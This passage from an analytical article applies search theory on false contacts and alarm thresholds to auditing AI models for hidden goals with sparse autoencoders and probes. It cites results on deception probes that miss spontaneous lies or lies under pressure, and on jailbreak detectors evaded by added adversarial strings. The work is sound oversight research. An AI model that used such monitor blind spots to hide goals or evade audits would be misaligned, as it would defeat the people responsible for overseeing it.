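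In the first ten hours, the wrecks slow the search as much as the noise does, because the searcher has had little time to mark any of them. Later, the noise slows it more. Reaching a 99% chance of success takes about 92 hours without false contacts, 152 with the wrecks and 368 with the noise.

These figures are mean-value approximations, which use the average number of false contacts even though the actual number varies between searches. The error is small here, since a calculation that allows for the variation still gives 0.71 for the noise and 0.90 for exactly ten wrecks. The figures also leave out the time needed to confirm the target itself. If that takes six hours too, the searcher has to meet the target by hour 94, and the probabilities fall to about 0.69 for the noise and 0.87 for the wrecks.

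Wrecks have an advantage over noise only if the searcher keeps records of them. A searcher who forgot which wrecks had already been checked, and spent six hours on each one every time it turned up, would do no better than 0.71. An auditor who rejects a feature without recording which one it was and why loses the same advantage. Records can also become less useful when the auditor trains a new sparse autoencoder, because its features will not match the old ones exactly and some of the old false leads may come back under new numbers.

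### Why faster scanning has a ceiling

Suppose that the searcher buys equipment that scans v times as fast. It meets the target v times as often, but it also meets false contacts v times as often, and each still takes τ hours to check. The effective rate becomes

vλ / (1 + vφτ)

As v grows, this approaches λ/(φτ) but never exceeds it. In the example with noise, the limit is 0.05/3, or about 0.0167 per hour, only a third more than at the original speed. There are ten false contacts for every contact with the target, and at six hours each they take 60 hours on average, even if scanning takes no time.

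| Change to the search with noise | Effective rate per hour | Chance of success in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125 | 0.71 |
| Scan twice as fast | 0.0143 | 0.76 |
| Scan ten times as fast | 0.0161 | 0.80 |
| Scan infinitely fast | 0.0167 | 0.81 |
| Halve the false contacts, or the time to check each | 0.0200 | 0.86 |

No published work seems to have measured λ, φ and τ for an interpretability tool, so the implications for audits are inferred from the formula. A hypothetical tool that tests 1,000 new features an hour with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 would produce ten false leads an hour. If each takes half an hour to check, every hour of scanning would require five hours of checking, and the auditor would get through about 167 features per hour of total time. A tool ten times as fast would raise this only to 196, while halving the original tool's false-alarm rate would raise it to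 286.

A tool that flags more features per hour may therefore look much more productive than it is, because checking the extra leads takes time. If those leads are worse than the old ones, for example because the tool now reports weaker signals, the effective rate can even fall.

The ceiling assumes that the auditor checks every lead and that false contacts never run out. If leads come with scores that partly predict their quality, a faster scan gives the auditor more to choose from, and checking only the best of them lowers the number of false contacts per true one. The ceiling also doesn't hold if the auditor can exhaust the false contacts. In the example with ten wrecks, scanning twice as fast raises the probability of success from 0.90 to 0.98, because checking the wrecks takes at most 60 hours however quickly they are found. A single SAE also has a finite number of features, but at the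 rates above, 100,000 features would produce about 1,000 false leads, which would take 500 hours to check. Within a budget of 100 hours, they would behave much like an unlimited supply.

### Fewer false contacts, faster checks or more people

The formula contains φ and τ only as a product, so halving either has the same effect. But an auditor has to lower each in a different way, with different risks.

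Sheshadri and colleagues lowered φ by filtering the output of their SAE tool before the agent saw it. Such a filter may also remove the target, which lowers λ too. If it halves the false contacts but also removes 40% of the true ones, the effective rate in the example falls from 0.0125 to 0.0120, so the filter slightly slows the search.

Grouping leads by cause lowers τ, and so does giving up sooner on slow leads. The formula uses the average time per lead, which a few long chases can dominate. If nine leads take an hour each and a tenth takes 51 hours, the average is six hours. But a hurried check may dismiss the real target. Equipment can involve a similar trade-off. Walsh (1970), in *The Effect of False Contacts on the Probability of Detecting a Submarine*, noted that longer-range sonars often give poorer clues for telling a submarine from something else. Such a sonar raises λ but may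 also raise τ.

Both remedies work best when φτ is large. If an auditor spends six minutes on false leads for every hour of scanning, eliminating them all would speed up the search by only 10%.

Another option is to give the checking to a separate team. Kress and colleagues include one in their model and assume it makes no errors. A separate team helps most if the broad search continues while it works. In the example, the noise creates three hours of checking per hour of broad search, so three people checking full time would just about keep up, and the search would run close to its full rate of 0.05 per hour. In practice, a backlog would build up because contacts arrive irregularly, so a fourth person would be useful.

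Giving the checks to a separate team shortens the search but saves no labour. If the one searcher and three checkers all searched and did their own checks instead, each would have an effective rate of 0.0125, and together they would reach the same 0.05. A separate team is more efficient only if its members check faster than the searchers would, or if scanning takes almost no human time.

The second condition often holds in an audit, because a computer can run the scan overnight. One auditor who only checks the scan's leads already works at the maximum rate of λ/(φτ). In the example, that rate gives a 0.81 chance of success in 100 hours. A faster scan would only add more unchecked leads, but a second auditor would double the rate.

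More people can also make matters worse if they all go to the same contact. Walsh simulated four helicopters searching for an hour, among 250 false contacts, for a submarine that was moving away from its last known position. If the crews always recognised false contacts, they found the submarine in 37.1% of the simulated searches. If they never did, a helicopter that met a false contact followed it for the rest of the hour. The success rate then fell to 25.6% when the other helicopters kept searching, and to 14.9% when up to four helicopters could join each chase.

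In that extreme case the extra helicopters could not help, since the crews' joint verdict was also always wrong. But joining in lowered the success rate under milder conditions too. When a crew recognised a false contact 60% of the time at each attempt, the success rate was 39.0% with one helicopter per contact and 35.0% with up to four. Walsh pointed out that an earlier study had assumed that a false contact occupied one helicopter and had no effect on the others. Multiplying the effective-rate formula by the number of searchers makes the same assumption. It would fail if a group of auditors, or of AI agents doing an audit, all dropped their own work to look at the most exciting lead.

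### The Poisson assumption

Noise is usually modeled as a Poisson process, but the effective-rate formula requires only the average rate. That average must be right for the particular search, however. Suppose that φ is 0.1 in half of all networks and 0.9 in the other half. With the overall average of 0.5, the formula gives a 0.71 chance of success in 100 hours, but the true chance is 0.96 in networks where φ is 0.1 and 0.54 in networks where it is 0.9.

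When false targets can be marked, the Poisson assumption describes their initial number. Dobbie found that the Poisson distribution is the only one for which removing a false target does not change the searcher's beliefs about how many remain.

The reason is that a find has two opposite effects. It removes one false target, but it is also evidence that there were many to begin with, since a searcher is more likely to run into one where they are common. Let q(n) be the probability that n false targets are present. The chance of finding one in the next moment is proportional to the number present. So after a find, the probability that n are left is proportional to

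(n + 1) × q(n + 1)

In a Poisson distribution with mean m, q(n + 1) equals q(n) × m/(n + 1). Therefore (n + 1) × q(n + 1) equals m × q(n), and the probabilities are in the same proportions as before the find. Conversely, the proportions stay the same only if each q(n + 1) is q(n) times a constant divided by n + 1, and only the Poisson distribution has that form.

For other distributions, the variance shows which of the two effects is larger. If the number of false targets has mean m and variance s², the expected number left after a find at the very start of the search is

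m + s²/m − 1

If the searcher knows that there are exactly ten wrecks, the variance is zero and the expected number left is nine. For a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten, the variance is also ten and the expected number left is still ten. For the clustered case in the previous section, where half of all networks average 2 spurious leads and the other half 18, the variance is 74. The first spurious lead then raises the expected number still to come from 10 to 16.4. (A distribution that is not Poisson can happen to have a variance equal to its mean, and then the first find leaves the expected number unchanged. But only with the Poisson distribution does this hold throughout the search.)

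Assuming that the number of false targets follows a Poisson distribution makes planning much easier. If the average is ten, the expected number left after z hours of broad search in the example is 10e^(−0.05z), however many the searcher has found, so a planner can work out the whole schedule in advance. Stone and Stanshine assumed a plan that ignores the number found. Dobbie observed that their other assumptions imply a Poisson distribution, which is the only case in which ignoring that number does not make the plan worse. Later work, including *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets*, has kept the Poisson assumption. In that paper, the searcher has to decide at once whether a contact is the target.

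When the assumption fails, a searcher can gain by learning during the search. McCray used the results so far to re-estimate where the target was and how the false targets were distributed, then adjusted the plan. In simulations, this raised the probability of finding the target by up to 12% over the best plan without such estimates. The gain persisted across different densities of false targets and different amounts of time needed to identify them.

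An auditor could do something similar using only a count of leads. Of the two types of network, the first (φ = 0.1) should produce about one false lead in ten hours of scanning, and the second (φ = 0.9) about nine. If the auditor treats any network with five or more leads as the second type, the guess will be right about 97% of the time, before anyone has checked a lead. The type matters for the budget because a 90% chance of finding the target takes about 74 hours in the first type and 295 in the second.

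## Choosing where to look when some regions produce more false contacts

So far we have assumed that the rate of false contacts is the same everywhere. On a real seabed, one area may have many wrecks and another almost none. A searcher then has to decide whether to start in the area most likely to contain the target, even if they would spend most of their time there checking wrecks. An auditor faces a similar choice about which layers of a network or groups of features to examine first.

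### Balancing effort between regions

Stone and Stanshine published a model of this choice in 1971 and extended it with Persinger in 1972. In the model, the searcher looks for one stationary target in an area that also contains false targets, which are real, stationary objects whose number follows a Poisson distribution. The searcher marks each false target after checking it. As McCray explains, they proved that if nothing interrupts a check, the searcher does best to investigate every contact immediately and continue until certain what it is.

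Let π be the probability that the target is in a given region, δ the expected number of false targets there, and τ the average number of hours needed to check one. The detection function b(z) gives the probability that z hours of broad search in the region will find any particular object there, whether it is the target or a false target. Its slope, b′(z), is the rate at which that probability rises.

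Now suppose the searcher adds a short spell of broad search, of length dz. It raises the probability of success by π b′(z) dz. It also turns up δ b′(z) dz new false targets on average, and checking them takes δτ b′(z) dz hours. The spell therefore uses dz + δτ b′(z) dz hours in all, and the return per hour is

π b′(z) / (1 + δτ b′(z))

The searcher should always work where this return is highest. Once the return in one region falls to that of the next-best region, the searcher divides time between them to keep their returns equal. If the returns differed, moving some time to the region with the higher return would raise the probability of success. McCray gives Stone and colleagues' condition in a more general form that allows for unfinished checks. When every check ends in a verdict, this form reduces to the formula above.

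For a random search, with time in units that make b(z) = 1 − e^(−z), the slope is e^(−z) and the return becomes

π / (e^z + δτ)

If k is the common level of return, the effort in each region is

z = ln(π/k − δτ)

wherever this is positive, and zero elsewhere.

In this example, the target is in a wreck field with probability 0.6 and on clear seabed with probability 0.4. In either region, broad search finds any given object at a rate of one per hour. The wreck field contains four wrecks on average, and each takes an hour to check, so δτ = 4. The clear seabed has no false targets.

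At the start, the return is 0.6/(1 + 4) = 0.12 per hour in the wreck field and 0.4 on the clear seabed. The search therefore begins on the clear seabed, even though the target is less likely to be there. It stays there until 0.4e^(−z) falls to 0.12, at z = ln(0.4/0.12), or about 1.20 hours. By then the probability that the target is on the clear seabed has dropped from 0.4 to 1/6. Without the wrecks, the search would begin in the more likely region and move to the other after 0.41 hours.

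| Total hours, checks included | Broad search in wreck field | Broad search on clear seabed | Chance of success | Chance if the plan ignores false targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 4.1 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 7.7 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

These figures use the average time spent on checks. Allowing for false targets doubles the chance of success in a short search but makes almost no difference in a long one, because in a long search the searcher has to check most of the wrecks under either plan. After 7.7 hours the two regions have had equal amounts of broad search, and from then on the wreck field gets more.

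If the false contacts in the first region never ran out, and each hour of broad search there always produced four hours of checking, the return there would be 0.12e^(−z). The search would again start on the clear seabed and stay there for 1.20 hours, but the clear seabed would now keep that 1.20-hour lead for the rest of the search.

In the model, broad search detects false targets as easily as the real one. McCray notes that ease of detection may differ in practice, and that a searcher can hardly know by how much in advance. The difference can matter a great deal. Suppose broad search detects each wreck five times as fast as it detects the target. The return in the wreck field then starts at only 0.6/21, or about 0.03, but rises as the searcher clears the wrecks. A searcher who looked only at the immediate return would stay on the clear seabed for 2.64 hours. It is better to move to the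 wreck field after about 1.53 hours, because two hours of broad search there, together with the checks they require, give an average return of 0.086 per hour.

Audits may well be in this situation, since a hidden goal's feature may be rare, and the sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested mostly missed rare features. An auditor should therefore judge a noisy region by what a sustained search would yield, because the first few hours may yield the least.

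A plan like this can also be hard to carry out at sea, because the best continuous plans tend to spread effort thinly over a large area. McCray describes this as inefficient or impossible for ships and underwater vehicles that have to follow a path. Computing time is easier to divide between regions of a network.

### A rule for one look at a time

Kress and colleagues treat the same choice in separate steps. In their search for a hostage, the sensor scans one city block at a time. Each block has a prior π, a sensitivity p and a false-alarm rate q. A scan takes c hours, and dealing with a false alarm takes C hours. To minimise the expected time to find the right block, the searcher should always scan the one with the highest value of

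pπ / (c + qC)

The numerator is the probability that the scan finds the target. The denominator is the scan time plus the expected time for a false alarm in a block that doesn't contain the target. If q is zero everywhere, the rule reduces to pπ/c, an older rule for sensors that never give false alarms.

Take three regions, with c = 2 hours and C = 20 hours.

| Region | π | p | q | Ignoring false alarms, pπ/c | Full rule, pπ/(c + qC) | When checking dominates, pπ/q |
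|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.075 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 1.8 |

The full rule starts with region 2, where the sensor is less sensitive but almost never gives a false alarm, because 30% of scans of an empty region 1 lead to a 20-hour check. If the searcher ignored false alarms, region 1 would come first, since it has the highest prior and the sensor works well there. Region 1 also comes first under the full rule if a check takes less than about 9.6 hours.

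The last column gives the limit when checks take so long that scanning time hardly matters. The ranking then depends on pπ/q, and region 1 drops to last place. Kress and colleagues show that this version of the rule also maximises the probability that the first detection is a true one. That is a sensible aim when sending a team is dangerous or the searcher will get only one chance. In *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets*, for instance, the search ends as soon as the searcher commits to a contact, even the wrong one.

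At the opposite limit, there are always enough teams to make the checks, so checks don't delay the scanning. If all scans take the same time, the searcher should then choose the region with the highest pπ. This gives the highest probability of success for any number of scans, so the searcher does not need to know in advance how many there will be.

An audit may be close to either limit, depending on who checks the leads. If one person checks the leads from an overnight scan, it makes sense to rank regions by pπ/q. If many AI agents can check leads in parallel, the ranking moves towards pπ.

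### Why the rule works

The proof compares two plans that differ only in the order of two consecutive scans. One plan scans region 1 and then region 2, and the other does the reverse. If neither scan finds the target, both plans have taken the same time on average and yielded the same information. The order matters only when the first scan finds the target and makes the second unnecessary.

If we scan region 1 first, we find the target there with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. We then avoid scanning region 2 and investigating any false alarm there, which would take 2 + 0.02 × 20 = 2.4 hours on average, so the expected saving is 0.40 × 2.4 = 0.96 hours. If we scan region 2 first, we find the target there with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. We then avoid region 1, which would take 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 hours on average, so the expected saving is 0.18 × 8 = 1.44 hours. We should therefore scan region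 2 first, which saves 0.48 hours more on average.

In general, region i should come before region j if

p_i π_i (c_j + q_j C_j) ≥ p_j π_j (c_i + q_i C_i)

and dividing both sides by the two brackets gives the rule. The comparison also explains why the denominator contains qC without any allowance for the chance that the target is in the region. The searcher saves the scan of j only when the target is in i, and in that case any signal from j would have been false.

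Kress and colleagues extend this from two scans to a whole search by taking any plan that delays the top-ranked region and moving that region forward one place at a time. The region keeps its top rank after a failed scan elsewhere, so no swap makes the plan worse. A false alarm removes a region from the search and leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, so the proof uses induction on the number of regions.

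In the example, a searcher who follows the rule and gets no signals scans the regions in the order 2, 1, 3, 2, 1. The searcher can work out such a list before starting and cross off any region the team clears after a false alarm. The list never needs recalculating, because a result in one region does not change how the others rank against each other. With this rule, the search takes about 8.8 hours on average to produce a correct signal in the target's region. It takes at least 9.5 hours on average if the searcher ranks the regions as if there were no false alarms.

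The rule changes the starting point but saves only about 7%, because any sensible searcher soon visits all three regions. The order would matter more with many regions and too little time to reach them all. The ranking can also stay the same despite fairly large errors in the inputs. Region 2 ranks first as long as its false-alarm rate is below 0.08, four times the assumed value.

### When a check clears only one feature

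A false alarm in the hostage model takes a lot of effort to resolve, but it settles whether the hostage is in that block. A team goes to the address the sensor points to and, if the hostage isn't there, searches the rest of the block. The team will therefore find the hostage if the sensor had the right block but the wrong house. Otherwise it declares the block clear, and nobody scans it again. In the three-region example, clearing region 1 would raise the probability that the hostage is in region 2 from 0.3 to 0.6.

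Checking a spurious feature achieves much less. Suppose an auditor finds that a suspicious feature in one layer responds to news reports about fraud. This rules out that feature, but another feature in the same layer could still represent a hidden goal. To match the hostage model, the auditor would have to search the whole layer exhaustively after every false lead, and no current tool can guarantee that such a search would find the goal.

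The rule survives in a slightly different form if each scan brings new false leads that have nothing to do with whether the target is present. This result is inferred here from the older rule for searches without false alarms. Each scan simply has a higher price, made up of its own time plus the average time for checking its false leads. If it produces m false leads on average, the auditor should choose the region with the highest value of

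pπ / (c + mC)

Unlike q, which is a probability, m can be greater than one. After a scan that fails to find the target, the auditor multiplies the region's π by 1 − p and rescales all the probabilities. The number of false leads doesn't affect this calculation, so an auditor who has rejected ten leads from a layer has no more reason to think it clean than if the same scan had produced none.

Often the same features will keep responding, so the leads will not be new. The auditor can then mark them as a searcher marks wrecks, and scanning the region will take less effort with each pass. A rule based only on the next scan will undervalue such a region, just as it undervalued the wreck field where false targets were easier to find than the real one.

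Kress and colleagues also assume that moving between regions takes no time, and warn that this is unrealistic for a drone following a road in search of bombs. In an audit, moving to another layer may mean training a new sparse autoencoder. If so, the auditor should count the training time and again judge the region by the return on a series of scans.

### Changing the plan during a search

Search plans differ in how much they use results. A fixed plan sets out the whole search in advance. A fully adaptive plan adjusts to each result as it arrives and accounts in advance for possible later results. In a semi-adaptive plan, the searcher follows a fixed plan for a while, updates the probabilities, makes a new fixed plan for the remaining time, and repeats. According to McCray, Stone proved that the best fully adaptive plan finds the target at least as quickly on average as the best semi-adaptive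 plan, which is at least as quick on average as the best fixed plan.

Fully adaptive plans are very hard to work out when false targets are present. In *Some Search Problems with False Contacts*, Dobbie solved an example with two locations and one false target. Even this small example required several contingencies and times for switching between them. As of 2017, McCray knew of no other solved case.

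Updating the plan during a search doesn't help when false targets follow a Poisson distribution and the searcher fully checks each contact as soon as it appears. The best semi-adaptive plan is then the same as the best fixed one, because finding false targets gives no information about how many are left. Updating can help under other conditions. In a simulation Stone reported in 1973, semi-adaptive plans cut the average time to find the target by up to 30%. They helped most when there were few false targets and checks took a long time, and less when the target's probability was concentrated in a few cells.

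McCray simulated a search for the flight recorder of a crashed airliner. The search area contained about ten false targets, such as rocks and rubbish, scattered at random, and an elliptical debris field that held the recorder and about seven pieces of wreckage. Checking a false target took an average of 16 units of time out of 200 for the whole search, so the searcher did not have time to check everything. The searcher could also leave a contact after an inconclusive check and return to it later.

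| Plan | Searches that found the recorder |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 51% |
| Semi-adaptive | 68% |
| Semi-adaptive, with new estimates of where the target and false targets are | 80% |

The ordinary semi-adaptive plan updated its probabilities only to account for places already searched without success. The improved version also used the positions of the contacts to estimate where the debris field was, and moved the search towards it. The gain of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the searcher divided the operation into eight or more stages, with little further benefit beyond sixteen.

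In the rules of Stone and Stanshine and of Kress and colleagues, false contacts make a region less attractive because checking them takes time. In the improved plan from McCray's simulation, a cluster of false contacts also makes a region more attractive, because the wreckage lies around the recorder. Both effects can apply at once, so a searcher should give a region a higher π if its false contacts are likely to have the same origin as the target, and still count the time needed to check them.

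The same could hold in a network. Finding several features for evading an auditor's questions in one group would be a reason to search that group more thoroughly. Finding a cluster of features about crime novels would not, because those features would have a different origin.

Looking for clusters can itself produce false alarms. McCray tested the method on 500 sets of points scattered at random. In theory, only about 6% should have shown evidence of a debris field above a certain threshold, but 23% did. When the debris field contained less than one false target on average, the improved plan seemed to do slightly worse than the ordinary one, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. It did clearly better when the field contained at least three or four. An auditor who redirects a search because of two similar features is therefore taking a considerable risk.

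### Choosing between groups of features

In a hypothetical audit, the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a hidden goal that the tools could find. The auditor divides the features into three groups: features about deception and concealment, features that respond when the model discusses its own training, and all other features in the last few layers. Scanning a group over one batch of new prompts takes half an hour, and checking each lead takes two hours. All the numbers in the table are invented.

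| Feature group | π | p per batch | False leads per batch, m | Hours per batch | Return per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and concealment | 0.10 | 0.5 | 12 | 24.5 | 0.0020 |
| The model's own training | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.0064 |
| Last few layers | 0.06 | 0.3 | 3 | 6.5 | 0.0028 |

The deception group is the most likely place for the goal, and the scan is most sensitive there, but it ranks last because each batch takes 24 hours to check. If nothing turns up, the auditor should scan the second group twice, the third once and the second once more before scanning the deception group. Together, these four batches take 14 hours and have a 4.9% chance of finding the goal, which is close to the 5% chance from a single deception batch that takes 24.5 hours.

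The 80% chance that there is nothing to find lowers the return in every group by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it does affect when to give up.

If the twelve false leads in the deception group are lasting features that the auditor can mark, only the first batch is slow. Five batches would take 26.5 hours and have a 9.7% chance of success, which averages about 0.0037 per hour, nearly twice the figure in the table. Marking also helps in the other two groups, so they would still come first, but an auditor with a week to spend should plan to reach the deception group and run several batches there.

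The auditor can also change the ranking by improving the tools. If a better probe cut the false leads in the deception group to three per batch without losing sensitivity, the group's return would rise to 0.0077, moving it from last place to first. Minder and colleagues' new crosscoder was an improvement of this kind for features that seem to exist only in a further-trained model. p and m also depend on how strong a signal must be to count as a lead.

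An auditor can estimate p by running the scan on model organisms, and can roughly estimate m by counting the leads from one batch before checking any. Both figures may vary across a network. *Toward Real-Time Planning for Robotic Search* (2018), a Virginia Tech dissertation, deals with a similar problem at sea, where a sensor's performance depends on local conditions that the searcher is uncertain about. An auditor who measured sensitivity in the middle layers and used the same figure for the last ones would miss this kind of variation.

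The prior is harder to check because nobody has a record of where hidden goals have turned up in ordinary models. The auditor can still calculate how wrong the prior would have to be to change the decision. With the other priors unchanged, the deception group would be the best one to search first if its π were above about 0.31, roughly three times the assumed value.

An auditor might also blend the opinions of several colleagues into a single prior. Hong shows that the best plan for a blended prior can have a lower true chance of detection than a composite of plans based on the separate priors. He also proves that the true detection probability of an optimal plan approaches one as the search time grows without limit. A mistaken prior therefore only delays success, but an audit with a deadline may run out of time first.

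## Setting the alarm threshold

Most tools for finding leads give each item a score, and the auditor chooses how high a score must be to count as a lead. This threshold determines both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. Lowering it catches more targets but produces more false contacts.

### The ROC curve

In papers on classifiers, sensitivity is called the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-alarm rate is called the false-positive rate (FPR). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold. At a very high threshold nothing counts as a lead, so the curve starts at (0, 0). As the threshold falls, the curve rises to the right until it reaches (1, 1), where everything counts as a lead. The curve for a useless test follows the diagonal between these points, and the curve for a good test climbs steeply at first.

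Suppose non-target scores are normally distributed with mean 0, target scores with mean 2, and both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1 catches 84% of targets and flags 16% of non-targets. A threshold of 2 catches 50% and flags 2.3%, and a threshold of 3 catches 16% and flags 0.13%. If we plot the share of targets caught against the share of non-targets flagged, the slope of the curve at threshold t is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a target is than a non-target to score exactly t. In this example, the ratio is e^(2t − 2).

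### The tangent rule

Let scanning an item cost c and checking a lead cost C. Almost all items are non-targets, so each item costs about c + FPR·C on average, and the chance of a detection is proportional to TPR. The auditor gets the most detections per unit of effort by maximising

TPR / (c + FPR·C)

This is the rule of Kress and colleagues for choosing a region, with the region held fixed and the threshold allowed to vary. Dividing top and bottom by C gives

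(1/C) × TPR / (FPR + c/C)

The second fraction is the slope of a line from the point (−c/C, 0) to a point on the ROC curve, so the best threshold is where the steepest such line touches the curve. When checks take more effort, the line starts closer to the origin and touches the curve lower down, at a stricter threshold.

At the point of contact the line and the curve have the same slope, so for the two normal distributions

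e^(2t − 2) = TPR / (FPR + c/C)

Solving this numerically gives the following thresholds.

| Cost of a check, in scans | Best threshold | TPR | FPR | Share of effort spent on false leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.73 | 0.61 | 0.042 | 30% |
| 100 | 2.47 | 0.32 | 0.0067 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 3.12 | 0.13 | 0.0009 | 48% |

When a check takes as much effort as 100 scans, the auditor gets the most detections per unit of effort by setting a threshold that misses two targets in three. A threshold of 1, which makes the two error rates equal, would yield only about a quarter as many. The estimate of this effort can be fairly rough. An auditor who assumes a check takes as much effort as 20 scans, when it really takes as much as 10, loses only about 4% of the detections per unit of effort. Mistaking 10 for 100, or 100 for 10, loses 30% to 39%.

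The prior multiplies the return at every threshold equally, so it does not appear in the rule. The best threshold can therefore produce leads that are nearly all false. In the earlier example with a thousand features, a lead at the threshold for 100 scans would have about a 1% chance of being the target.

An auditor who doesn't know the whole curve can still tell which way to move the threshold. In the earlier search with noise, checks took 75% of the time. Cutting false contacts by 10% would reduce the total time by 7.5%, so raising the threshold that far is worthwhile if it loses less than 7.5% of the detections.

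### Why the area under the curve is not enough

Researchers often compare probes by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For the two normal distributions, it is 0.92. AUC is the right measure for an auditor who ranks 1,000 features by score, knows that one of them is the target, and checks them in order until they find it. Each of the other 999 features has a 1 − 0.92 = 0.08 chance of ranking above the target, so the auditor will check about 80 false leads on average.

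Most audits have to stop sooner, and then only the left end of the curve matters. Suppose a second probe gives half of all targets a higher score than any non-target but cannot tell the other half from non-targets. Its AUC is only 0.75. If a check takes as much effort as 100 scans, the second probe still yields 2.6 times as many detections per unit of effort as the first, because it can catch half the targets with no false alarms. If a check takes the same effort as a scan, the first probe is better. The better probe also depends on how many of the 1,000 features an auditor has time to check. With time for about ten checks, the auditor has a 50% chance of finding the target with the second probe and 37% with the first. With time for 40, the chances are 52% with the second probe and 60% with the first.

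Real ROC curves can also differ from those that normal score distributions would produce. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, tested a probe for false reports on 37 deceptive and 295 other task records. The AUC was 0.979, which would imply a sensitivity of about 71% at a false-alarm rate of 1% if the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread. But the probe caught 18.9% of the deceptive records at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

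Under the tangent rule, the 5% threshold is the best of these three points if a check takes less effort than about 51 scans, and the 2% threshold is best above that. The 1% threshold is never best, because tightening from 2% to 1% halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the detections. These figures are only illustrative because *AgentDecept* counts false alarms per turn and detections per record. A 2% false-alarm rate per turn gives about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in ten turns, if false alarms are independent across turns.

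An overall AUC can also be high when the probe hardly detects one type of target. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 for a lie detector on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the lies in the test came from models that had been told to lie. An auditor looking for a hidden goal cares mostly about spontaneous lies, which made up 9% of the deceptive responses for the smaller model and 4% for the larger. On these lies, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.72.

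### Whether another look helps

A strict threshold makes sense if a target missed once may be caught later. At a sensitivity of 0.32, two independent looks find the target with probability 0.54, five with probability 0.85 and ten with probability 0.98. But if the probe can detect only 40% of targets, and detects those 80% of the time on each look, its sensitivity on the first look is still 0.32, and further looks cannot raise the overall probability of detection above 0.40.

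For example, suppose an auditor has 1,000 features to search, and each takes one minute to scan and 100 minutes to check. One pass at the strict threshold takes about 28 hours, so 83 hours allow three passes with new prompts. If the misses are independent, the three passes find the target with probability 0.68. If the target gets the same score each time, they find it with probability 0.32. The auditor could instead scan once, lower the threshold and spend the remaining time on about 40 checks, which would find the target with probability 0.60 in either case. The three strict passes are better only if the auditor is more than about 77% sure that the misses are independent.

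Misses by real probes are often far from independent. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that read a model's internal state to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get answers the model would normally refuse. One type of jailbreak adds a string of odd text to a harmful request. The study tested 850 of these, each with a different request, on a detector that compares a prompt's activations with stored examples. On Llama-3, at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the detector caught 0.7% of them. Without the added string, it caught 96.9%. Trying hundreds of different requests barely helped, because all the prompts shared the feature that caused the miss.

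A different method can succeed where repeating the same one fails. In the original set of these jailbreaks, an ordinary linear probe caught none at a 1% false-alarm rate on any of the four models tested. A simple measure of the wording's improbability caught all of them on three of the models. That measure's AUC averaged about 0.6 or less over twelve types of jailbreak, so anyone choosing a method by average AUC would have discarded it.

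Tehabsim and colleagues also replaced a quarter of the first detector's malicious examples with prompts of the missed type. On Llama-3, this raised detection of that type from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change did not improve detection of the missed type and lowered the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. An auditor who retrains a probe to close one gap therefore needs to retest it on all the other types.

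Sometimes the targets fall just below the threshold. On Llama-2, the detector caught 11.4% of the original set at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. Lowering the threshold slightly would therefore have helped much more than searching again at the old one.

If a probe ranks targets below non-targets, more looks only repeat the error. The standard deception probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.984 when the model had clear instructions to lie, but did worse than chance on lies told under pressure. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure had an AUC of 0.697 on those same lies. The researchers chose this probe after seeing the results, so the gain is an upper estimate, but changing the probe still helps more than running the old one again.

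Some searches allow only one look. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) models a weapon that flies once over an area and attacks the first object it classifies as a target, so a mistaken attack ends the search. In an example with one real target and an average of 25 false ones, the best constant threshold has a sensitivity of 0.723. The weapon then hits the target with probability 0.535 and something else with probability 0.318. Limiting the probability of a mistaken attack to 0.2 requires a sensitivity of 0.563, but lowers the probability of hitting the target only from 0.535 to 0.483.

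In Kish and colleagues' model without such a limit, the best threshold starts strict and loosens during the flight, because a late mistake wastes less of the remaining search. But they found that varying the threshold improved the chance of a hit by at most 3.4%. An auditor who finishes scanning with time left should also lower the threshold, since checking weaker leads is then the best use of that time.

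### The Gemini probes

Google has put probes into its Gemini models to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts. The last weight is so high because attacks are rare and the developers strongly want to avoid flagging ordinary users.

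Hard negatives are harmless prompts that resemble attacks. One asks how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach, and others ask for a security review of some code. The researchers made the test data differ from the data used to set the threshold. For example, they set the threshold using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested it on ordinary prompts that were all about coding. The probes were trained only on short prompts, but the long prompts in the test averaged over 900,000 tokens.

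An earlier version of the work gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The table compares the error rates of the chosen probe design under the two weightings.

| Test set | Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.2% |
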